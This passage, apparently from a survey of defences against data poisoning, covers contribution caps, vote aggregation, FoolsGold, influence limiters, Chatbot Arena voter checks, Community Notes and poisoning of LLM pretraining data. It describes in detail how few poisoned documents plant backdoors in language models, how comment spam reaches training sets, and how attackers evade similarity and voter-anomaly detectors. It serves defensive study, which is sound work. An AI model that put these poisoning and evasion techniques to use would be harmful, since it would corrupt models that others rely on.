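The protection also requires a lot of noise. One standard method for publishing a total limits each user's contribution to T and adds noise with an average size of T ÷ ε. With a cap of 20 and ε = 0.1, the noise in the mail provider's total number of reports averages 200, or about 2% of the 10,120 reports that remain. With a cap of 500, it averages 5,000, or about a third of the 15,400 that remain.

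Operators often choose a larger ε to get useful results. Amin and colleagues mention that staff at the US Census Bureau had to accept a value far higher than the method's inventors intended. At ε = 5, a single contributor can multiply the chance of an outcome by up to about 148. Sun and colleagues added much less noise than privacy would require, so their results are experimental and come with no useful guarantee of this kind.

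### A guarantee from voting

Another approach is to train many separate models and let them vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Sort the training examples into k parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random settings so that the same data always produces the same model.
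3. Give each new input to all k models and use the label with the most votes.

Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models call a message "spam" and 30 call it "not spam". If 20 votes switched, the result would be a 50–50 tie. So if ties go to "spam", no attack that adds or deletes up to 20 examples can change the answer. If ties go to "not spam", the guarantee holds for up to 19 examples.

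This guarantee applies to one prediction at a time, and a close vote gives little protection. On a standard set of handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were guaranteed to keep their predicted label even if an attacker added more than 500 examples, or nearly 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, the guarantee covered at least half of the test images against only nine added examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the attacker removes one version and inserts another.

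The original method allows one contributor to change many votes, because the seller's 5,000 reports would be spread across every part. An operator could instead put all reports from one account in the same part, so that they train only one model. Each account could then change at most one vote, however many reports it sent. Levine and Feizi did not test this version, but their argument still applies if each report's part depends only on its account. A seller with 21 accounts could still overturn the vote in the example.

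The drawback is that each model is trained on only a small part of the data. If the provider splits the 10,120 capped reports among 100 models, each is trained on about 100, which may be too few for a good filter. The pharmacist also changes at most one vote. One model learns to accept her mail, but the other 99 can outvote it unless they were trained on similar reports from other people.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method by using each example more than once. There may be little room for much larger improvements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture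 is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

### Choosing the cap

A low cap discards honest data and a high one needs more noise to hide each user. Amin and colleagues work out the best compromise for a total. With a cap of T, the expected error is at most

T ÷ ε + the sum of everything above the cap

The first part is the noise and the second is the bias from discarded data. The sum is smallest when T equals the kth largest contribution, where k is 1 ÷ ε rounded up.

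For the 1,000 honest users in the example, when ε = 0.2 the rule sets the cap at the fifth largest contribution, 500. The error is then 2,500, all of it noise, because the provider discards nothing. A cap of 10 would add only 50 of noise but discard 4,900, for an error of 4,950. When ε = 0.05, the rule sets the cap at the twentieth largest contribution, 10. The error is then 200 + 4,900 = 5,100, compared with 10,000 for a cap of 500. Stronger privacy therefore calls for a lower cap on the same data.

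Amin and colleagues tried this on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. They compared their rule with caps at the median and 95th percentile of ratings per user. Neither percentile worked well for every ε. Later papers refine the choice of cap for particular statistics. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) covers counts by category, and *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) covers averages.

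Training a model involves a similar compromise between bias and noise. Capping the most active users' contributions introduces no bias if all users' data is alike, but Amin and colleagues note that very active users often behave differently from occasional ones. They also found no cap that removes both the bias and the noise, even with unlimited data. In their simulations, the best cap affected only two to eight users.

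These rules are meant to keep the result close to what the full dataset would give, but the full dataset includes the attacker's contributions. With a cap of 500, the formula counts discarding 4,500 of the seller's 5,000 reports as a loss. An operator worried about poisoning therefore has reason to choose a lower cap than the formula suggests.

Attackers can also influence a cap that the operator calculates from the data. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, sets a new cap every day from a percentile of contributions per person. Suppose the mail provider used the 95th percentile, without added noise. With only its 1,000 honest users, the cap would be 10 reports. If the seller opens 60 accounts that send 500 reports each, more than 5% of accounts now send 500, and the cap rises to 500. His share of the data is then 67%, compared with under 6% if the cap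 had stayed at 10. Setting the cap from an earlier, trusted period avoids this, though the cap may become out of date.

To enforce any cap, the operator must know which data came from whom. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that this conflicts with the principle of storing as little personal information as possible, because the operator has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete. The paper adds that a tight cap removes what may be the most unusual or interesting data.

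This loss falls mostly on the honest users who contribute the most. In the example, a cap of 20 removes 96% of what each of the ten busiest users sent and reduces their share of the honest data from 34% to 2%. These users can't choose which of their reports remain, because Amin and colleagues' method keeps the first ones from each user. An attacker who knows the cap can pick the 20 most damaging reports and send only those.

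If the ten busiest users are pharmacies, and hardly anyone else receives orders for medicines, the filter has 200 reports instead of 5,000 from which to learn to recognise such orders. The provider could give known pharmacies a higher cap, but anyone who broke into one of their accounts would get the higher cap too.

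## How can a system limit only the contributors it suspects?

A cap on every contributor restricts the busiest honest users most. An operator with some idea of who is suspicious can limit only those contributors. This again requires a detector, but mistakenly limiting an honest user's contributions does less harm than removing them.

The mail provider has several fairly mild options for an account it suspects. It can give the account's reports less weight in training, delay using them for a week so that other evidence has time to arrive, or ignore the account for a fixed period. It can also ask the owner for more proof of identity, such as a phone number, which makes extra accounts harder to create but doesn't show that a report is true.

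Limiting how often someone contributes has different effects from limiting how much each contribution counts. Suppose the pill seller sends 100 reports a day. A rate limit of 10 a day and a weight of 0.1 both leave him with the influence of ten ordinary reports. The pharmacist sends two a day, so the rate limit doesn't affect her, but the weight removes nine tenths of her influence. A rate limit therefore suits a suspect who sends too many reports, while a lower weight suits one whose reports look wrong. A lower weight is also easier to undo, because the provider still has all the reports.

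### Clients that are too alike

In federated learning, one possible ground for suspicion is that two clients resemble each other too closely. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, use it in a defence called FoolsGold. They assume that Sybil clients working towards the same false result send updates that are more alike than those of honest clients. In each round, the server does the following:

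1. Add each client's new update to the sum of its earlier ones. Single updates vary a lot by chance, and the sum shows more clearly where a client is pushing the model.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of sums. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Length makes no difference, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update.
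3. Note each client's highest similarity with any other client.
4. "Pardon" clients that merely resemble a more suspicious one. If client A's highest similarity is lower than client B's, multiply A's similarity to B by A's highest and divide by B's highest.
5. Subtract each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divide all the results by the largest of them, so that at least one client keeps its full influence. Call the result a.
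6. Convert a into a learning rate, the number by which the server multiplies the client's update:

learning rate = κ × (ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) + 0.5)

The server raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The setting κ is 1 in most of the tests.

Suppose the mail provider trains its filter on users' phones. The pill seller's two phones have a similarity of 0.95. The pharmacist's phone has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them, because her data is also about medicines, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The seller's phones get a learning rate of 0 and ordinary users' phones get 1. The pharmacist's phone gets 0.65, but would get 0 without the pardon.

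The last step makes the response less gradual than it sounds. When κ is 1, any client whose value of a is below about 0.38 gets a learning rate of 0, and any client whose value is above about 0.62 keeps its full influence. Only clients between those two values are partly limited.

FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers, unlike a trimmed mean or the method of Mi and colleagues, because it reduces a client's learning rate if even one other client sends very similar updates. It also doesn't need an honest majority, and it worked in a test with ten honest clients and 990 Sybils. The sixth step was essential in that test, because 990 clients with a learning rate of only 0.02 each would outweigh ten clients with a rate of 1. When Fung and colleagues removed the step, the attack succeeded.

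Another experiment compared FoolsGold with the median and the trimmed mean. Ten honest clients each held images of a different digit, and the Sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. Only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s, so a few Sybils could outweigh it. The median and the trimmed mean failed as the number of Sybils grew, but FoolsGold still worked against nine. FoolsGold requires at least one honest client with correct data for each class. The server also has to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

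FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are similar to each other, so it can miss a lone attacker. It did worst in the tests with a single malicious client. In one of these, on records of network intrusions, it also penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest adding Multi-Krum, a rule that discards the updates furthest from their neighbours. Together, the two defences stopped a simultaneous attack by a lone attacker and five Sybils, which neither could stop alone. But the operator has to set how many updates Multi-Krum discards, and so must again estimate the number of attackers.

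Attackers who know the rule can try to look less alike. For example, two Sybils can use the same list of random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The updates then differ, but the random numbers cancel out when the server combines the updates. This evaded detection when the server compared all the model's parameters, but not when it compared only the most important tenth or less. When the server compared only around one parameter in a hundred, however, honest clients began to look alike too, and the model became less accurate.

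Sybils can also calculate how similar their updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. If that happens in a quarter of rounds, the attacker needs four Sybils to match the influence of one honest client. Fung and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough accounts can beat FoolsGold this way, but the attacker has to guess how much similarity the server will tolerate.

### Honest clients with similar data

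Suppose two pharmacists at the same hospital have phones that send updates with a similarity of 0.9. FoolsGold gives both phones a learning rate of 0, and the pardon doesn't help, because neither looks more suspicious than the other. Honest clients with similar data can therefore be excluded even when there is no attack.

Fung and colleagues varied how much data their clients shared, and attack success stayed below 1%. But they had only ten honest clients, all of which took part in every round. In *CONTRA*, Awan, Luo and Li (2021) tested FoolsGold with 50 or 100 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round, and a more realistic mix of data. They compared it with their own defence, CONTRA, while between 5% and 50% of clients tried to make the model mistake one class for another. The table gives averages in per cent. The loan data consists of lending records, with one client per US state.

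| Dataset | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FoolsGold | Accuracy, CONTRA | Attack success, FoolsGold | Attack success, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90 | 77.41 | 82.15 | 2.66 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84 | 73.85 | 78.03 | 2.94 | 0.82 |
| Loans | 85 | 77.75 | 82.30 | 4.04 | 1.00 |

Both defences kept attack success low, but the model lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Awan and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's larger loss to its mistakenly penalising honest clients. Some of the loss may come from the uneven data, which can't be ruled out with only one no-attack figure per dataset.

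CONTRA also adds up each client's past updates and compares the sums. It averages a client's k highest similarities, whereas FoolsGold uses only the highest, so an honest client with one close match is penalized less. The operator can base k on an estimate of the number of attackers, which FoolsGold does not need.

CONTRA then lowers suspects' learning rate and makes the server less likely to invite them to later rounds. Each client starts with a reputation score of 1. Whenever a client takes part, its score falls by a small amount (0.1 for the image datasets) if its average similarity is above a threshold and rises by the same amount if not. The server ranks the clients partly by this score and invites those at the top.

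Choosing clients by score could make it hard for an honest client to recover from a low score. In the published algorithm, a client's score changes only in rounds when it takes part. If the server follows the ranking strictly, a client near the bottom is never invited and so cannot improve its score. An operator could avoid this by reserving a few places in each round for clients chosen at random.

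CONTRA shares FoolsGold's weakness against a lone attacker. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 1.9% of the time with 20 malicious clients and 8.43% of the time with one. Adding Multi-Krum reduced the single-attacker rate to 2.7%.

### Ignoring a client for a while

A permanent ban loses any good data a client would have supplied later. *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a test in which the server banned two poisoned clients from the third round on. The final model still lost accuracy, most likely because it had less data to learn from. This was only one test, but it gives some reason to try shorter exclusions first.

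Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023), in *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, propose a scheme in which the server keeps reconsidering its decision:

1. Compare a client's update with the median of the other clients' updates, parameter by parameter, and record the largest gap.
2. Average these gaps over a block of updates, and mark the block as suspicious if the average is above a set limit. The tests used blocks of five updates.
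3. Ignore the client during the next block if more than half of all its blocks so far were suspicious.
4. Keep scoring the client while ignoring it, and readmit it when the suspicious share falls below half.

If six of a client's ten blocks are suspicious, the server stops using its updates. After three more normal blocks, the suspicious share falls to six out of thirteen, or 46%, and the server starts using the client's updates again without an appeal or human review.

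Shalom and colleagues prove that the server will eventually ignore every attacker and no honest client, provided that each block is less than 50% likely to flag an honest client and more than 50% likely to flag an attacker. Over many blocks, correct results will then outnumber mistakes. The proof assumes that most clients are honest and that they all hold similar data.

The second assumption fails for the pharmacist. If her unusual data makes most of her blocks look suspicious, the majority rule will exclude her as long as her work stays the same.

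The rule is also slow to limit attackers with a good record. A client that behaves well for 100 blocks can then attack for another 100, or 500 updates at five per block, before its suspicious blocks outnumber the others. The guarantee applies to the long run and does not limit the harm done before then. Counting only recent blocks would make the response faster but cause more mistakes by chance.

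In the tests, one attacker joined 4, 9 or 19 honest clients training a model to read handwritten digits, and gradually pushed it towards labelling every image a "9". The attack succeeded without a defence, even against 19 honest clients, but the model went on learning normally when the scheme was in place. Shalom and colleagues measured the model's errors but did not report how often the server excluded an honest client.

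### New accounts and earned influence

These limits depend on an account's history, which a new account doesn't have. If the provider cuts the seller's weight to 0.1 but gives every new account a weight of 1, he'll open another one. Fung and colleagues note that Sybils can leave and rejoin to stop a server from connecting their activity.

Extra accounts also weaken the evidence against each one. In the earlier example of borderline messages, an account that sent 100 reports could mark 60 as "not spam", 10 more than expected, before it looked suspicious. Ten such accounts could add 100 extra "not spam" reports, while a single account that sent all 1,000 reports could add only about 32. Splitting the same number of reports among k accounts multiplies the undetected bias by √k. Unusually, additional Sybils can make an attack on FoolsGold easier to spot.

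One remedy is to give newcomers very little influence and let them earn more. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise a method of this kind, the influence limiter, for sites that predict how much a person will like a film or a product. When someone rates an item, the site records how the rating changed its prediction for a particular user. If that user later rates the same item, the site can see whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Each rater has an allowance:

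allowance = c ÷ n + error removed so far − error added so far

Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept from them. The site scales down the effect of each rating so that the error it adds cannot exceed the allowance.

Suppose the error in a prediction is at most 1, c is 1 and n is 1,000. A new account can then add at most 0.001 of error. If it first improves predictions by a total of 0.3, it can later worsen them by up to 0.301, so its net damage is still at most 0.001. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can do net damage of at most 1, equal to one completely wrong prediction. This limit holds no matter how few of the other raters are honest. Under the limiter, honest rating is also the quickest way to gain influence, so nobody has a reason to distort their ratings.

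A limit on net damage doesn't protect any particular item. An attacker can rate hundreds of films helpfully and then do all the damage the limit allows on the one film he sells. Resnick and Sami mention a market where people could pay to have articles rated highly on Digg, a site where users voted on articles. A buyer there cares about the rating of one article, not the average error.

The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect, although a false rating can distort later predictions too. The same kind of allowance would miss backdoors in training data, as Reject On Negative Impact does.

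This protection also limits honest newcomers, because the site ignores most of what they contribute at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater, over all the items they rate, grows no faster than the logarithm of n ÷ c. A small allowance permits only a small improvement, so the allowance grows in proportion to its current size. If each good rating can at most double it, a newcomer who starts at 0.001 needs about ten good ratings to reach 1. One who starts at 0.000001 needs about twenty, so preparing for a thousand times as many fake accounts only doubles the number of good ratings needed.

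That loss is minor for a user who goes on to rate 5,000 films, but it may include nearly everything contributed by a user who rates only eight. A site where most users rate only a few items would therefore ignore much of the data from its honest users.

Resnick and Sami show that, in the worst case, any method with the same guarantee must lose a comparable amount of information, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed person from one who guesses at random. A system that could withstand an unlimited number of Sybils would therefore have to ignore everyone, so an operator who uses earned influence still needs some way to make accounts scarce.

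The pharmacist's reports may improve the filter for other pharmacists and hardly anyone else. The influence limiter can account for this by keeping a separate allowance for each user or group that receives predictions, but she then has to show each of them that her reports are useful. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses a related problem in which people repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Its system limits the damage from each malicious user, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes.

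### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site calculates each model's score from these votes, so dishonest votes can distort the ranking much as poisoned examples distort a classifier.

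The site's designers described a test for anomalous voters in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific papers, uses the same test and sets out the calculation. For each vote, it computes

p = (earlier votes at least as high as this one + 1) ÷ (all earlier votes on this pair + 1)

Suppose the site records 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first one wins, and that the second has won 9 of 99 earlier comparisons. A new vote for the second model has a p of 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. A vote for the first has a p of 1, since every earlier vote was at least 0. The site then combines all of a voter's results in one figure:

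M = −2 × the sum of ln(p) over the voter's votes

It checks M at five randomly chosen points in the voter's history and flags the voter if M exceeds a limit at any of them. The limit comes from the chi-squared distribution and rises with the number of votes. A setting called α controls how strict the test is.

After ten votes with a p of 0.1 each, M is about 46. With α at 0.1, the limit is about 35, so a check at that point flags the voter. If the same person also casts ten votes with a p of 1 each, M stays at 46, but the limit rises to about 60 and a check no longer flags them. A dishonest voter can therefore avoid being flagged by also casting ordinary votes. The formula is also one-sided, so a vote for the same weak model would have had a p of 1 if the site had listed the two models in the other order.

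To measure the test's errors, the designers hand-picked 25 anomalous users, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. With α at 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal users. By the usual definitions, that is a true positive rate of 52% and a true negative rate of 96%. *Chatbot Arena* instead reports rates of 90% and 60–70%, which fit the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14) and the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36).

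If only 1% of a site's 10,000 users were anomalous, the same rates would give 52 correct flags and 396 wrong ones, for a precision of about 12%. The true figure could be much better or worse, because the rate of wrong flags is estimated from one error among only 25 people. The anomalous users in the test were careless or bored, and a deliberate attacker would try harder to look normal.

A test that relies on past votes can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* is about people's rising standards for language models. If honest users now choose "both are bad" more often, their votes will look unusual compared with old ones. Comparing new votes only with recent ones would reduce this problem.

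*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined the site's defences in collaboration with its developers. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users. The developers were adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a puzzle-based test to keep out automated voters. At the time, the developers knew of no attempts to manipulate the real ranking, so the evidence for these defences comes from simulations and cost estimates.

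The paper estimates what an attack would cost as

(number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of actions × price of an action) + preparation

With no defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action is almost free, so the attacker has about $440 left for preparation. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, because each account needs an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Most honest users already have one of these, though some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit increases the number of accounts the attacker needs. The paper suggests that a site could set the limit at the median of honest users' activity, but about half of them would then reach it.

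Suppose an attack takes 10,000 actions, each account can perform 100, and accounts cost $1 each. The attacker needs 100 accounts, which cost only $100. Paying someone one cent to solve a puzzle for each action adds $100. A rule that rejects or down-weights prompts the site has seen before would cost the attacker much more. The paper estimates that each new prompt costs about $2.20 to prepare, or $22,000 for all 10,000. Unlike the login, this rule limits how much a vote counts and needs no information about who cast it. But it would also discount the votes of honest visitors who ask a common question.

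The paper also tested a check that compares a user's choices with those of typical users. The check simulates many honest voters and flags a user whose choices are less likely than those of 99% of the simulated voters. It caught a simulated attacker who favoured one model and voted at random on the others, but an attacker who followed the public ranking on the other models easily avoided detection.

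*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them when voting votes a little differently from real users. Larger alterations made attackers easier to detect but made the public ranking less accurate. The paper concludes that a well-funded attacker could still hire real people to vote, and that defences can only make manipulation more expensive.

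### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, runs Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm shows it publicly if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. X publishes the algorithm and the data, so outsiders can check how the algorithm treats contributors.

Like the influence limiter, the programme makes newcomers earn their influence. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, a 2022 announcement which uses the programme's earlier name, explains that contributors start with a Rating Impact score of zero. They can rate notes immediately, but can't write any until the score reaches five. Social Media Today reports that the score rises when someone's rating helps to identify a note that the wider group later finds helpful or unhelpful. Only ratings made before a note has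 a result count, so contributors can't earn points by copying a public verdict.

A writer whose notes repeatedly end up with the status "Not Helpful" loses points, and the site may temporarily lock their ability to write. A locked contributor can still rate other people's notes, which is how newcomers earn the right to write. The site therefore keeps receiving evidence about the contributor while they can do little harm. A client that CONTRA no longer invites cannot provide such evidence.

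X also applies a milder limit through a tab called Needs Your Help, where it asks contributors to rate certain new notes. It chooses these notes partly by the writer's record, so a note by someone with a poor record may take longer to collect enough ratings, but it can still appear in public.

At first, Twitter's Community Notes required only new contributors to earn the right to write notes. It later extended the rule to everyone because, according to an announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the rule had greatly improved the average quality of notes. The announcement gave no figures. The rule may have improved notes by keeping out bad writers, by teaching newcomers what a good note looks like as they rated other people's work, or both.

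The programme also made Sybil accounts harder to obtain. In 2022, contributors needed a phone number from a trusted US carrier, at least six months on the site and no recent rule violations. An attacker could still buy phone numbers, but would also have to wait six months or find older accounts. The same conditions kept out honest people who had just joined or lived in other countries.

Rating Impact rewards people for predicting the group's verdict, which isn't quite the same as being right. A pharmacist who correctly rates a note about a medicine as unhelpful earns nothing if the other raters never agree with her. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* found that most of almost two million notes stayed in a category called "Needs More Ratings" and were never shown to the public. Ratings on notes without a verdict don't help anyone unlock the ability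 to write notes, so people who mostly rate disputed subjects may wait longer than those who choose easy cases.

Columbia Journalism Review also found users on the messaging service Telegram trying to push public notes back into "Needs More Ratings", where readers wouldn't see them. A phone check does little against such a group if its members are real people with one account each. They can also earn good scores on uncontroversial notes and act together only on the few they want to hide.

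## What can be done when contributors cannot be identified?

To remove or limit a contributor, an operator needs a record of who sent what. Developers of language models take most of their training text from web pages, which have an address but no reliable record of their authors. They can still check whether a page has changed, delete repeated text and limit how much they take from each site. These measures stop some attacks but do little against a person who spreads a small amount of text over many sites.

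### Pages, sites and people

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the origins of this text are often complex, layered and opaque. Most developers include a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

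Suppose the pharmacist writes a blog about medicines. One page might contain her article, a passage from a manufacturer's leaflet and forty comments from strangers, including one from the pill seller. The crawler stores the page as a single document under her blog's address. If the developer deletes the document because of the pill seller's comment, the pharmacist's article is deleted too.

In data crawled from the web, the closest thing to a user account is the domain name, but domains don't correspond reliably to people. A blogging service may host a million writers on one domain, and one person can register fifty domains. Domains also change hands, because anyone can buy one when its owner stops paying for it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call any notion of which domains to trust in general web crawls "ad-hoc at best".

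### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a few poisoned documents can affect a model when nearly all of its training text is clean. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the text. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and extra runs of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

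Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers could measure it during pretraining. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise was over 200 for every size of model.

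The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough for both. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

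These results are a problem for limits set as a percentage of the training data. Suppose a developer takes at most 0.001% of its training tokens from any one source. For the 600-million-parameter model, that is 120,000 tokens, or about 71 poisoned documents of the average length in the study, which is fewer than the number that failed on that model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents, which is six times the number that worked. A fixed number of documents per source is a better limit against this kind of backdoor than a fixed share.

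Percentages still matter for attacks that make a model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed

relative rise in perplexity = C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, doubling the corrupted share would multiply the damage by about 2.8.

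Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more documents. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas current collections contain trillions. The main pretraining tests also stopped before the training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in a partly trained model called Pythia, then fine-tuned it to answer German questions in English. Attack success fell to almost zero. But the fine-tuning opposed the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no examples that oppose it.

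Two papers from 2026 give different answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning and two further stages of training, in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. A second design for the poisoned text was much weaker. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share of the 250 documents in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. The result shows that a backdoor can survive later training, but it does not show whether one planted with a few hundred documents would.

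By contrast, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean pairs of better and worse answers disabled a backdoor. That backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so it may have been easier to remove than one learned in pretraining.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many sites let visitors add text, so an attacker doesn't need to own a website to poison training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a poisoned comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in the stored copies with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, without posting anything on a real site.

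Next, they put the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. This gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

The filters judge whole pages, and they rejected most pages with ordinary comments too. Of those, only 7.2% passed.

At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped the ones without comments would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

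The real number could be higher. Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account, and moderators may delete a comment before the crawler arrives. The figure of 250 also comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so it may not apply to comments of 37.5 words.

Graf and colleagues tested the effect of such text by pretraining models on short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models generally kept less of the bias after fine-tuning, whereas *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that its attack worked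 better on larger models. This may be because a biased opinion shows up in ordinary answers, where fine-tuning can correct it, while a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting each page with a language model before training. After rewriting, only 1.2% of the pages poisoned with random characters still had a working example of the gibberish attack. In another attack that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of pages and the content of the answers in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore promising against strange-looking triggers but much less effective against fluent opinions.

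Graf and colleagues did not test the other responses they suggest. The last two columns of the table are an assessment of how each might work in practice.

| Proposed response | Who would do it | What honest people could lose | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments, or filter them separately, when extracting text | Model developer | Useful comments, such as a pharmacist's correction | Publish articles instead |
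| Give less weight to pages with open submission forms | Model developer | Part of the page author's influence | Post more comments, or register on sites that need a login |
| Compare snapshots and flag pages with new comments | Model developer | Recent comments, and perhaps the whole page | Comment on new pages before the first snapshot |
| Require a login to post | Website | Comments from people who won't register | Buy or create accounts |
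| Limit how often someone can post | Website | A few comments from very active users | Post once on each of many sites |

Filtering comments separately looks the most useful of these, because the developer can do it without help and keep the pharmacist's article. It would be less useful for a forum, where every page consists of users' posts.

The last two depend on website owners. The model's developer has no authority over them, but they have their own reasons to reduce spam. WordPress, a program for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments in the separate count, so a change to its default settings could reach many sites at once. But a posting limit on each site would do little to stop someone who leaves one comment on each of 6,300 sites.

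### Checking that data has not changed

Some image datasets contain only captions and links, and each user downloads the images separately. Someone who buys an expired domain used in those links can replace its images, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new ones. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

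One solution is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any part of the file does. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download program discards images that don't match. A developer can run this check without knowing who owns the domain that hosts the image.

Discarding images whose hashes have changed also removes images that honest website owners have edited. Carlini and colleagues checked Conceptual Captions 3M, which originally had 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Nearly all of the changes were probably harmless, such as resizing, because a search of the dataset found no sign of a poisoning attack through purchased domains. A perceptual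 hash is unaffected by small changes to an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes this check too.

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of ten datasets. By the 2024 version of their paper, six datasets came with hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, and four LAION collections. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they observed. LAION-400M's maintainers left the use of hashes optional because many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

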